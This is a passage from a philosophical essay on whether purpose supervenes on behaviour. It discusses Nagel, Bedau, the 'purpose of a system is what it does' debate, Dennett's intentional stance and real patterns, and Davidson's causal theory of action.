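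Behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if V has more than one member. For a homing missile, Γ is hitting the target, and V contains every course the target could take that the missile could match. For the woodpecker, Γ is eating a grub, and V contains every arrangement of trees and grubs in which the bird finds one. A missile that can hit targets on many courses is more plastic than one that can hit them on only a few.

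But plasticity does not require an agent to correct itself. A funnel delivers marbles to the same spout from anywhere on its rim, but if a twig holds up a marble, nothing in the funnel frees it. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, therefore required persistence as well. As Tugby summarises it, a system is persistent with respect to a result if it compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. Such a system must be sensitive to what throws it off course. The missile turns back after a gust of wind, and the woodpecker flies round a branch placed in its way.

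Nagel also applied the definition to processes inside the body. Bedau describes one of them, the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. If an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level is normal again. This system has a goal in Nagel's sense, although it isn't an agent. Nagel thought that a part's function depended on the goal of the system it belonged to, so the function of shivering, for instance, is to help keep the body warm.

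### Taylor's objections

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 paper almost line by line. That paper defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object therefore "behaves" if things are moving around it. This objection does little to undermine the paper, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had already said that the definition was too broad to be useful until subdivided, and the still object would not count as active.

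Taylor also complained that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation". Usually, he noted, calling two things correlated means only that they stand in some mutual relation, and in that sense nearly everything is correlated with something. A landslide finishes in a definite spatial relation to the valley floor, and a clock reaches a definite relation to noon once a day. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the clock because, they said, its movement does not strive towards any specific final condition, but "strive" is one of the words a definition of purpose ought to explain.

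Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, remarking that there seemed to be little in their paper to which Taylor did not object. Their example of the car comes from this reply. It is less helpful than it looks, because they describe the car as following the man with the clear purpose of running him down, so we already know its purpose before we compare the driver with the machine. We also need to know how alike the two are. A human driver might brake if he recognised the man as his brother, while the machine might not. But if they would act alike in every circumstance, it is much harder to say what the machine lacks.

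Like most people, the driver usually knows what he is trying to do without watching the car. Someone might raise this as an objection to the view, but it concerns only how he finds out his purpose. He could have a special way of knowing about a pattern in his own behaviour, just as he can tell without looking that his legs are crossed.

### Why a pendulum has no goal

Bedau's main objection is that plasticity and persistence are far too common. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if it is pushed away. A pendulum at rest returns to rest after a gust of wind disturbs it. Both systems are plastic and persistent, but nobody supposes that the marble is trying to reach the bottom.

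Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau tries several ways of understanding this requirement:

- If it means that at least two independent variables must affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since its length changes with the temperature.
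- If it means that at least two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet below it qualifies.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the blood-water system fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the state of the blood.
- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because persistence requires the two to balance.

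Nagel's later answer was that a goal-directed system brings about this balance through its own structure. His example was the governor on a steam engine. Its arms spread further apart as the engine speeds up, and the governor then slows the engine down. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. But the marble's behaviour also depends on structure, since it no longer returns to the bottom if we smash the bowl. Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another, with electromagnets and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The result would be complicated but would still have no goal.

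The older papers contain a better answer than any of these, but it isn't sufficient either. Perry distinguished a tendency to reach equilibrium from a tendency to maintain it. Maintaining it requires the system to hold a reserve of energy that the disturbance releases. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly counted behaviour as active only if the object supplied the energy for it. A pendulum gets the energy for its return from the push that displaced it, so the question of purpose doesn't arise. But a star like the sun draws on its own reserve to undo a disturbance, and nobody thinks that it is trying to keep its size. If something compresses the star's core, the core heats up, its nuclear fuel burns faster, and the extra pressure expands it again.

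Another possible reply is to accept that the pendulum is goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only to a very small degree. In their field theory, an entity is goal-directed when something larger surrounds and guides it. A torpedo, for example, moves through the sound field that spreads out from a ship. The field guides the torpedo back wherever it strays, which explains its persistence, and the torpedo can start from anywhere in the field, which explains its plasticity. Goal-directedness increases with the number of nested levels and with the number of such systems working side by side, so a dung beetle, which has many levels, is more goal-directed than the ball, which has one.

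Nagel had rejected this kind of reply because it would make nearly every process goal-directed, so the term would no longer distinguish anything. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree helps with that worry. But if nesting and multiplying parts raise the degree, Bedau's elaborate pendulum would presumably score higher than the simple one, though it seems no closer to having a purpose. Field theory is also better at explaining how an agent stays on course than at explaining which result the agent is after. One of McShea and Babcock's own examples is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, steering by the Milky Way. The beetle's goal is to get its ball away from other beetles, but we can't learn that from the light of the galaxy.

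Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour is not good for anyone. He imagines an animal with a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases the marble rolls just as before, but now it belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau concludes that a system's inner causal workings do not determine whether it has a goal.

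This shows more about the parts of agents than about agents themselves. The marble has acquired a function, but the purposes belong to the animal and the people. It is also doubtful that purpose requires value, since people pursue goals that harm them and everyone else. Bedau could reply that he meant only that value is part of what makes systems goal-directed in general, but he would then need to explain how something good directs a system towards a harmful goal. Still, nobody has repaired Nagel's definition so that it clearly excludes stars and includes woodpeckers.

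### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a management consultant and cyberneticist, coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Taken literally, it is the crudest version of the pattern view, because it defines a system's purpose by its actual effects alone. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) defends his earlier attack on the slogan in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*.

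One of his examples is a cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients. The slogan implies that its purpose is to cure two-thirds of them. But if someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more, it would eventually take it. If the cure rate were rising to 70 per cent, the hospital would immediately fire anyone who suggested bringing it back to 66. We can predict both responses if we suppose that the hospital is trying to cure as many patients as it can.

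The slogan also makes every side effect a purpose. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide. Alexander imagines a department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Both systems transport people and emit carbon dioxide, but they plainly have different purposes.

Some of Alexander's critics took the slogan to be about evidence. One thought Beer meant that outside analysts should treat a system as a black box and ignore what people claim it is for. Another quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who wrote that the best way to deduce a system's purpose is to watch how it behaves for a while. Alexander accepts this as a specialist's method, but he thinks it wastes information. If a president bans the sale of advanced chips to China, we can learn why partly from his statements and from who lobbied him.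 But as with the students' football match, what people say is also behaviour, so using it as evidence doesn't conflict with the pattern view.

Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the slogan as a rule of thumb for cases where bad results come from a system's incentives rather than the difficulty of its task. If a civil service hopes to bring about rapid change but rewards caution, Reddy thinks the slowness it produces better approximates its purpose. He attributes goals to individuals, who have mental states, and purposes to systems. An institution's founders and its present leaders may want different things, and he sees no good way to choose among them. Alexander uses "goal" and "purpose" as synonyms, and says the service aims at rapid change but fails because of bad incentives.

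Part of this dispute is verbal. Reddy asks what role a system plays and compares its purpose to that of a bird's wings, so by "purpose" he means something close to a function. He uses the word "function" itself for the inner organisation from which we can tell how a system's behaviour would vary in different environments. Rosenblueth and colleagues, whose 1943 paper he draws on, instead counted the way output varies with input as part of behaviour. If we follow them, how the hospital would react to a better treatment is part of its behaviour, even if nobody ever offers one.

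Leah Libresco Sargeant, another commenter, proposed asking whether a system would readily switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. Alexander finds this interesting but worries about who would do the switching. A charity's donors and board might gladly stop paying its chief executive a large salary, while the chief executive would resist. We can still ask what the charity would do once everyone had argued it out, but the answer may reflect a compromise rather than a single purpose. Like the case of Ruth and Tom, these tests all depend on what would happen in other circumstances, so they count against the slogan but not against the claim about dispositions.

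### Failure and too many goals

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a machine's purpose could differ from what it ended up doing. They described a machine that overcorrects and misses a moving light, and still called the light its goal. But they began by supposing that someone had designed the machine to hit the light. Without that supposition, it is less clear how they could have found the goal in a series of ever wider swings.

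Braithwaite's definition runs into the same difficulty, because it identifies a goal by the circumstances in which the agent reaches it. According to Tugby, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such theories "trial and success" theories. We could drop the requirement of success, but Israel Scheffler, in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), argued that we would then have too many goals to choose from. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse or for a bird.

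The hole may even be empty, in which case there is no goal-object and the 1943 definition does not apply. The cat cannot reach a definite correlation with a mouse that does not exist, or receive signals from one.

The obvious repair is to say that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, which can be true even if the hole is empty. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream. His example of a baby raises a similar problem even when the behaviour succeeds. When the baby cries, its mother regularly stops what she is doing and cuddles it, so the crying is plastic with respect to both the interruption and the cuddle.

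We can often separate such results by varying one without the other. Suppose the father picks up the baby while the mother carries on working. If the baby stops crying, its goal was probably the cuddle. The biologist E. S. Russell's rules for recognising goal-directed activity, given in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, support this test. Russell observed that such activity normally ends when it reaches its goal. For example, a rat stops eating a particular food once it has satisfied its appetite for it.

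The cream example needs a different test. Offering the cat cream shows what else it likes, but not why it is crouching at this hole. We should ask where it would crouch if the smell of mice came from another hole. If it would move to that hole, and if where we last left the cream would make no difference to where it crouches, then it is waiting for a mouse. Such tests cannot separate results that occur together in every possible circumstance, and formal work on goals shows that many goals can fit the same complete policy. But in Scheffler's own examples, the results can occur separately.

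### Goals as powers

Tugby doubts that any statement about what the cat would do can define its goal. He considers the simplest such definition, on which the cat is crouching to catch a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would persist until it caught it. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would forget the mouse, so the definition implies that it was never crouching to catch one.

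Philosophers already knew this problem from their attempts to define dispositions. Suppose we define a live wire as one that would carry current if a conductor touched it. A device that cut the power the instant anything touched the wire would make that conditional false, even though the wire was live until then. In 1997 David Lewis proposed adding the condition that the object keep the inner properties responsible for its disposition. The same condition would deal with the salmon case, since we would consider only cases in which the cat kept the relevant state of mind.

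But something outside the agent can also prevent success. Tugby develops an example of Douglas Ehring's, a bird of prey that tries to kill but only ever wounds, perhaps because its prey casts unusual shadows that confuse it. The bird keeps its inner properties and still fails, and someone who looked only at the results would say that its goal was to wound. We could add that the bird would kill its prey if there were no obstacles. But if we define an obstacle as anything that prevents the kill, this means only that the bird would succeed unless something stopped it, and the list may never end if we try to name the obstacles instead.

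Defenders can loosen the definition. Tugby mentions David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that something has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. The cat would go after the mouse in most cases, so one offer of salmon would not matter. Tugby considers this one of the more promising ideas, though critics worry that "a suitable proportion" may turn out to be whatever proportion gives the right answer.

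Tugby prefers not to reduce goals to anything else. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a power, a real property directed towards a certain kind of result. The power explains why the cat would chase the mouse, whereas earlier theories held that facts about what the cat would do made the mouse its goal. This accounts for failure, since a power can exist without ever producing its result. It also comes closer to meeting Peirce's demand for an explanation. The drawback is that we no longer have a definition of goals in other terms, and Tugby admits that it is unclear how the account would handle goals that nobody could possibly achieve.

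Purpose may still supervene on dispositional behaviour despite these difficulties with definitions. Each counterexample refutes a particular conditional, but supervenience concerns everything an agent would do. The cat that salmon would distract still differs from a cat with no interest in mice, because it would chase a mouse when nobody was offering salmon. There may be some such difference in every case, even if no one can state it in a short formula.

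The bird of prey is the hardest of these cases, since it is supposed to behave as if its goal were to wound. But we can ask what it would do without the shadows, or with a wounded animal lying in front of it. If it would strike again until the animal was dead, it differs in disposition from a bird that hunts to wound. If it would leave the animal alive in every circumstance, however easy the kill, then with Tugby's powers we could still say that it was trying to kill, but we would have little reason to believe it.

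## The view that purpose is what best interprets behaviour

Braithwaite and Nagel looked for a formula that would separate purposes from other patterns in behaviour. Interpretationists think we don't need one, because we already have a method for identifying purposes. When a woodpecker flies from trunk to trunk, we ask what it would have to want and believe for its movements to make sense, and we settle on a desire for grubs. On their view, to have a purpose is just to be best interpreted as having it, so the bird is hunting for grubs if the best interpretation of everything it does and would do includes that purpose.

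### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we find out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

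When even the design is out of reach, we can take the intentional stance:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever, according to those beliefs, would best get it what it wants.

Dennett gives rules for the middle two steps. We should credit an agent with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could easily learn how many people wear glasses, but she won't unless she cares. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man might believe a falsehood because he rightly thinks that the friend who told him is clever and has no motive to deceive him. For desires, we start with survival, food,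 comfort and the absence of pain, then add whatever the agent takes to be the best means to these. Bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation. We assume perfect rationality at first and lower our expectations if the agent falls short.

Suppose Ruth walks to the station on the first morning after the trains stop. She may want exercise, as Tom does, or she may be trying to catch a train, not having heard the news. Once she has read the notice on the station door, she ought to know there are no trains. If she takes the bus from outside her house the next day, we conclude that she had been walking to catch the train.

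The method does not presuppose the purpose it is meant to discover, even though its second step mentions that purpose. An interpreter can begin with a guess about the agent's goals, use it to guess the agent's beliefs, and revise both when predictions fail. The final guesses are correct because of how well they predict behaviour, and we can judge that without knowing the purpose in advance.

Dennett claims that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably yields many predictions of its behaviour. He applies the strategy to clams, chess computers and thermostats. He also mentions an electrician who, when explaining how to protect a water pump, said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

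This looks like the problem of the pendulum again. Dennett answers with the example of a lectern, which we could describe as wanting above all to stay where it is. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. Saying that a pendulum wants to hang straight down adds just as little. Attributing wants to a woodpecker helps a great deal, because few of us could predict its flight in any other way. This is a better test than Nagel's, but its result seems to depend on what the person making the prediction already knows, since attributing wants to lightning helped the electrician somewhat but wouldn't help a physicist.

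### Real patterns

Dennett's Martian example is a reply to the objection that, on this view, purposes may be only a convenience for people who cannot predict behaviour from physics. The Martian can chart every physical event but knows nothing of beliefs and desires. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which an Earthling uses beliefs and desires to make a prediction, which comes true despite all the branching physical paths the Martian has charted. Without the Earthling's strategy, this success would seem inexplicable. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed patterns in human affairs that hold across a great deal of physical variation.

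In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more exact with pictures made of 900 black or white dots each. A program printed the same five black bars in every picture and added different amounts of noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the noise changed only a few dots, giving the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and listing the exceptions takes fewer. According to Dennett, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

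Information theory tells us roughly how much the bars save. If each dot independently has a probability p of being wrong, the exceptions take about this many bits:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

With a tenth of the dots wrong, that comes to about 420 bits, and with a quarter wrong, about 730. The rule itself adds a few more. With half the dots wrong, the total reaches 900, so the rule saves nothing and the bars are no longer visible. A pattern can therefore be real even though it gets many details wrong, and the number of bits it saves is a mathematical fact.

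Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Everything that happens on the grid follows from this rule. One can build a working computer out of such cells and run a chess program on it. To predict the next move by the rule, an observer would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the same result in her head by looking for the best move. She might occasionally be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. Even so, her method is far shorter than applying the rule, and its success is not due to anything about her.

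### Solving for beliefs and goals together

Dennett's rules are loose, and he admits leaving aside hard questions about irrational agents. Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked more exactly what makes an interpretation correct.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. To learn what the speaker's sentences mean, she needs to know what he believes, but she can hardly learn what he believes until she understands his sentences. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that she must work out both at once, and takes decision theory as a model. Choices raise the same difficulty, since a man who picks up an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or want to look respectable and expect sunshine.

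The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way round this in the 1920s. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and doesn't care in itself whether the next car to pass is red. We offer her two gambles. One gives her coffee if the car is red and tea if it isn't, and the other gives her tea if it is red and coffee if it isn't. Say she is indifferent between them. If p is how likely she thinks a red car is, and u measures how much she wants each drink, then

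p·u(coffee) + (1 − p)·u(tea) = p·u(tea) + (1 − p)·u(coffee)

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(u(coffee) − u(tea)) = 0. She does prefer coffee, so p must be one half. We have found out what she believes without knowing how strongly she wants either drink, and we can now use the belief to measure her desires. If she would be equally happy with a glass of juice or with either gamble, then she wants juice exactly halfway between tea and coffee.

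The calculation works only if she weighs outcomes by how likely she thinks they are. Davidson likewise thought that an interpreter must assume that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. For Davidson it is a condition of interpreting anyone at all, because if a speaker might believe anything whatever, nothing he said would be evidence of what he meant. (Davidson also held that the reason for which someone acts must cause the action, so he did not think that fitting an interpretation was enough.)

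Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asks how all the physical facts about a man named Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. Lewis includes facts about the particles in Karl's body, his physical history, what causes what, and what would have happened in other conditions. He leaves out anything already described in terms of beliefs, desires or meanings.

Two of Lewis's constraints apply to Karl's attitudes. Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and wanting what we would in his place, assuming he shares our way of learning from evidence and our most basic values. Rationalisation requires those beliefs and desires to make sense of his behaviour. If his arm goes up, raising it should be a good way of getting something he wants. Other constraints concern language. For example, we should take Karl to be generally truthful, and his attitudes should come out the same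 whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behaviour and the evidence he has encountered, and then use them to work out what his words mean.

Rationalisation alone is far too permissive. If we attribute suitable beliefs to Ruth, it allows that she walks to the station to wear out the pavement and catches the train to avoid suspicion. Charity excludes this, because nobody with her upbringing and our basic values would want to wear out the pavement. The choice between goals therefore depends heavily on charity, and so on our own values.

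### An interpreter in the supervenience base

Suppose that the standards of good interpretation are the same for everybody. Then some function, Int, takes an agent's dispositions D and environment E and returns the best interpretation of its purposes:

P(x) = Int(D(x), E(x))

Interpretationism makes an agent's purposes depend only on its dispositions and environment, so two agents with the same dispositions in the same environment must have the same purposes. It can therefore explain why purpose supervenes on these facts. For Dennett, it makes no difference what produces the dispositions, so a chess program that looks up every move in a vast table could want to win as much as one that calculates, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

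The formula includes the environment because dispositions do not settle which particular things an agent is dealing with. Two dogs with the same dispositions may dig in two gardens for two different bones, though both are after the same kind of result. Leaving out history is harder to justify, because Dennett and Lewis both attribute beliefs partly according to what an agent has had the chance to learn. Someone who thinks that dispositions in an environment are enough must say that the past helps us to find the right interpretation but isn't part of what makes it right. Lewis, by contrast, says in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind and we should consider its other members too. If what is typical of an agent's kind helps to determine its desires, then two agents with the same dispositions might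 differ in purpose because they belong to different kinds.

The standards might also vary between interpreters. If I attribute to you whatever I would want in your place, then my values affect the result, and we need a separate function for each interpreter k:

P(x, k) = Int(D(x), E(x), k)

Purpose then supervenes on behaviour, environment and interpreter together. The same agent could have one purpose relative to you and another relative to me, with no further fact about which it really had.

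Dennett thinks something like this can happen. W. V. Quine argued that the evidence never singles out one correct translation of a speaker's words, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses how Davidson, Lewis and Dennett treat this idea. Davidson thought it harmless, since two good interpretations differ only as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do. Dennett disagrees, because two good interpretations, unlike the two scales, can lead to conflicting predictions. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she wants and predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always allowed for, as Brown did when she ordered steak instead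 of lobster. If neither can improve his scheme by studying such cases, Dennett sees no deeper fact that would make one of them right, and he says the choice between them is up to the observer.

The supervenience claim concerns Ella's total dispositions, and Brown and Jones know much less than that. Her total dispositions include whether she would kill herself in those very circumstances, so someone who knew them all would have nothing left to bet on. Two interpreters with that knowledge could still disagree about whether her act expressed what she wanted or was a lapse from it, which is the disagreement relevant to the claim.

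This doesn't refute the claim that dispositions in an environment fix purpose. If Ella had a double with the same dispositions in the same surroundings, Brown's and Jones's interpretations would each fit the double as well as they fit Ella. The two women would seem to differ only if we used Brown's interpretation for one and Jones's for the other. We could instead say that an agent has exactly those purposes that all the best interpretations give it. The facts that fix purpose would then once again exclude the interpreter, but we would have to accept that there may be no fact about what Ella wanted.

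### Fact or projection?

A different suspicion is that goals come entirely from us. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha considers processes that theorists have long grouped together as goal-directed, such as a salmon's journey to the stream where it hatched, the healing of a wound and a tadpole's growth into a frog. They all reach an end state despite disturbances, but we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its way by studying how a tadpole becomes a frog. Psychologists have also found that people see purposes where there are none, from early childhood. So these processes may have little in common except that they seem purposeful to us.

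Okasha thinks we could resist this conclusion if the processes shared some internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the end state and helps to bring it about. He doubts that behaviour is enough, because what a process actually does leaves its goal badly underdetermined. He says facts about what it would do in other circumstances might help, but he prefers to appeal directly to the inner causes.

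An interpretationist can answer that systems with purposes need not share a mechanism. The cells that play chess in the Game of Life have little in common with a human player's brain, but the same description predicts the moves of both. The interpretationist can add that a bias towards seeing purposes makes some of our attributions mistaken but leaves room for correct ones, just as people who see faces in clouds also see real faces.

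Experiments can sometimes show which attributions are mistaken. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the route and plan it first. But researchers found that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Okasha concludes that explaining the detours by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic. Okasha is right about the plan, since a spider with a plan would presumably cope when the lines were misleading, but it doesn't follow that the spider isn't trying to catch its prey. Such tests give more support for attributing beliefs and desires to scrub jays. The jays put off hiding food when other birds are watching and choose places that the others can't see, and some researchers argue that only beliefs and desires explain this.

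Okasha allows that Dennett may be right to deny a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one did. But there could still be clear cases on both sides, as with most things that come in degrees. He adds that if some behaviour only appeared to come from genuine goals, but did so in every respect and on every test, no experiment on animals could distinguish it from behaviour that really did. Whether there is such a difference would be a question for philosophers, and it is the same question as whether two agents could behave alike in all circumstances and have different purposes.

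Okasha is more favourable to evolutionary biologists' metaphorical talk of goals. They may say that a rat kills its malformed young because it doesn't want to waste resources on them. A single trait can have a function, but only a whole animal can want something, and describing the animal this way assumes that its traits mostly serve one overall end. This assumption can fail, as when an ant is infected with a liver fluke. The ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The climb helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, but is disastrous for the ant. Since most animals do have this unity, Okasha thinks that treating them as agents captures a real pattern in nature.

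### Who draws the line round the agent?

We understand the infected ant much better if we separate it from the fluke, and it is the observer who decides to separate them. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that all agents depend on such decisions. A system behaves as if it has a goal when many different starting states lead to a few final ones, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. In physical terms, its entropy falls. If N equally likely starting states lead to M equally likely final states, the fall in bits is

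log₂ N − log₂ M

The fundamental laws of physics are reversible, however, so information about where the ball started cannot disappear. It must pass into something we have left out of the description.

Samengo's main example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. All the gas gradually collects on the left, whatever its initial arrangement. If we consider only the gas, it has lost entropy and behaves as though it wanted to shrink. If we include the demon and its memory, which records where each molecule was, the total entropy stays the same and the goal disappears. Samengo concludes that observers produce agents by choosing where to draw the agents' borders.

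This conclusion is stronger than the example supports. We choose whether to talk about the gas alone or the gas and the demon together, but we don't choose whether the entropy of either falls. Similarly, a town's population may rise while its county's falls, but the people who drew the boundaries didn't cause either change. Samengo herself says that the merits are shared, since the tree of life develops whether or not anyone divides it into agents. Falling entropy is also a poor test of having a goal. The gas passes it, but a dealer who shuffles a new pack of cards seems to fail, since the cards start in one order and could end in almost any.

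The argument does show that the supervenience formula can be applied only after someone has decided what x and y are, since it compares the behaviour of x with the behaviour of y. If one observer counts the fluke as part of the ant and another does not, they are describing the behaviour of two different things rather than interpreting one agent's behaviour in two ways.

### Rosenberg, Dennett and useful fictions

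Alex Rosenberg goes further than Samengo or Okasha and denies that there are any purposes. He shares Dennett's naturalism, the view that science describes all there is, but thinks Dennett has tried to soften its implications. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), Rosenberg argues that naturalism requires a thoroughly disillusioned view of the world. Nora Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021) summarises an exchange of letters in which Rosenberg and Dennett debated whether purposes are real.

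Rosenberg holds that Darwin explained purpose away. Natural selection accounts for what living things do without appeal to purposes, so anyone who wants to keep them must show how a reason could become a cause. Dennett answers that there were good reasons for things long before anything could think of them. Bears have a good reason to hibernate and trees have a good reason to grow tall, but neither they nor the natural selection that produced these traits represents those reasons. People do represent reasons, mostly in language, and a representation is a physical thing that can cause other things. If a mother tells her son that apples are good for him and he eats one, her telling him is part of the cause. This meets Rosenberg's challenge for people, but it works less well for the bear, whose reason to hibernate still seems to be a fact about its ancestors.

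Ammann also reports Dennett's reply to the worry that we could read anything into anything. Composing even a small crossword with two different solutions is hard, and finding two quite different translations that both fit everything people have ever said is practically impossible. So if we find one reasonable solution to a long enough cipher, we have found the solution. This reply is compatible with what he says about Ella, despite the apparent tension, because Brown and Jones agree about nearly everything, and the argument from ciphers only makes it unlikely that two completely different accounts of Ella would work equally well.

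Another objection is that purposes are useful fictions, like a frictionless surface in a physics problem. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are themselves only useful simplifications, since the earth and the moon are not really two points, while Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real. Dennett replies by defining his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no one has any use for it. A centre of gravity helps us to represent real forces, and Dennett thinks that is the kind of reality worth arguing about. Purposes have it too, because people who bet on what others will do by considering what those others want can expect to win, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers find.

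The reply works against the view that goals exist only in the observer's mind, because bets based on a fiction would not keep winning. It also fits the supervenience claim. Two objects with the same distribution of mass cannot have different centres of gravity. If purposes depend on dispositions in the same way, agents with the same dispositions cannot have different purposes.

But we might expect a purpose to do more than a centre of gravity does. Peirce thought that a kind of result is a purpose only if it helps to explain why the behaviour occurs. Dennett thinks his patterns pass this test. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. In this sense, we can show by experiment that what people believe and want makes a difference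 to what they do. We don't learn from the experiment what goes on inside the people who stop to read the sign, and Dennett doesn't think we need to.

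## The view that purpose is an inner cause, and its critics

On Dennett's view, we can know that people stopped at the restaurant for a free lunch without knowing what went on inside them. Davidson thought purpose depended on something inside the agent. In the case of Larry and the barber, the haircut was Larry's purpose because his desire for it, not his desire for cream soda, caused him to go.

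In 1963, Davidson argued that people's reasons explain what they do by causing it. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were then convinced that reasons could not cause anything. If Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, they did not count the decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to end that consensus, and his causal theory of action became the dominant view.

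### Two reasons for one journey

Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), begins with the question of how a reason is related to the action it explains. Someone who acts for a reason favours actions of a certain kind, perhaps from desire, duty or a passing whim, and believes his action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair of attitudes a primary reason. Like Peirce, he thinks wants are general, since many different movements would satisfy a man who wants to turn on the light.

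But someone can have a primary reason for an action, perform the action, and still not have done it for that reason. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Both reasons make the trip sensible, so that can't be what makes meeting Carol its purpose. Davidson answers that Amelie's desire to meet Carol caused her to go and her desire to meet Steve did not.

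Davidson's opponents thought that we explain an action by redescribing it. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm, and we understand the movement once we see it as signalling a turn. Davidson replied that we often redescribe events by naming their causes, as when we say that an injured man was burned. Describing the setting is not enough either, because the driver may know that he ought to signal and how to do it, yet raise his arm at the right moment to wave to a friend.

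*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a thesis on Davidson's argument, questions how much the causal answer achieves. To explain why Amelie acted on one reason rather than the other, a causal theorist must add that it was the stronger motive, and someone who denies that reasons are causes can say that too. This is a fair criticism of the causal theory as an explanation of why Carol mattered more. It is less damaging to the theory as an account of what it was for Amelie to go for Carol's sake. The causal theory can answer that question, but a comparison of strengths cannot, because she might have had a strong desire to see Steve that played no part in the trip.

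If Davidson is right, Amelie's actual behaviour can't fix her purpose, any more than Ruth's or Tom's could fix theirs. She might see both friends in Chicago, and so might a woman who went there to see Steve. To know which purpose she had, we need to know what happened inside her before she bought the ticket.

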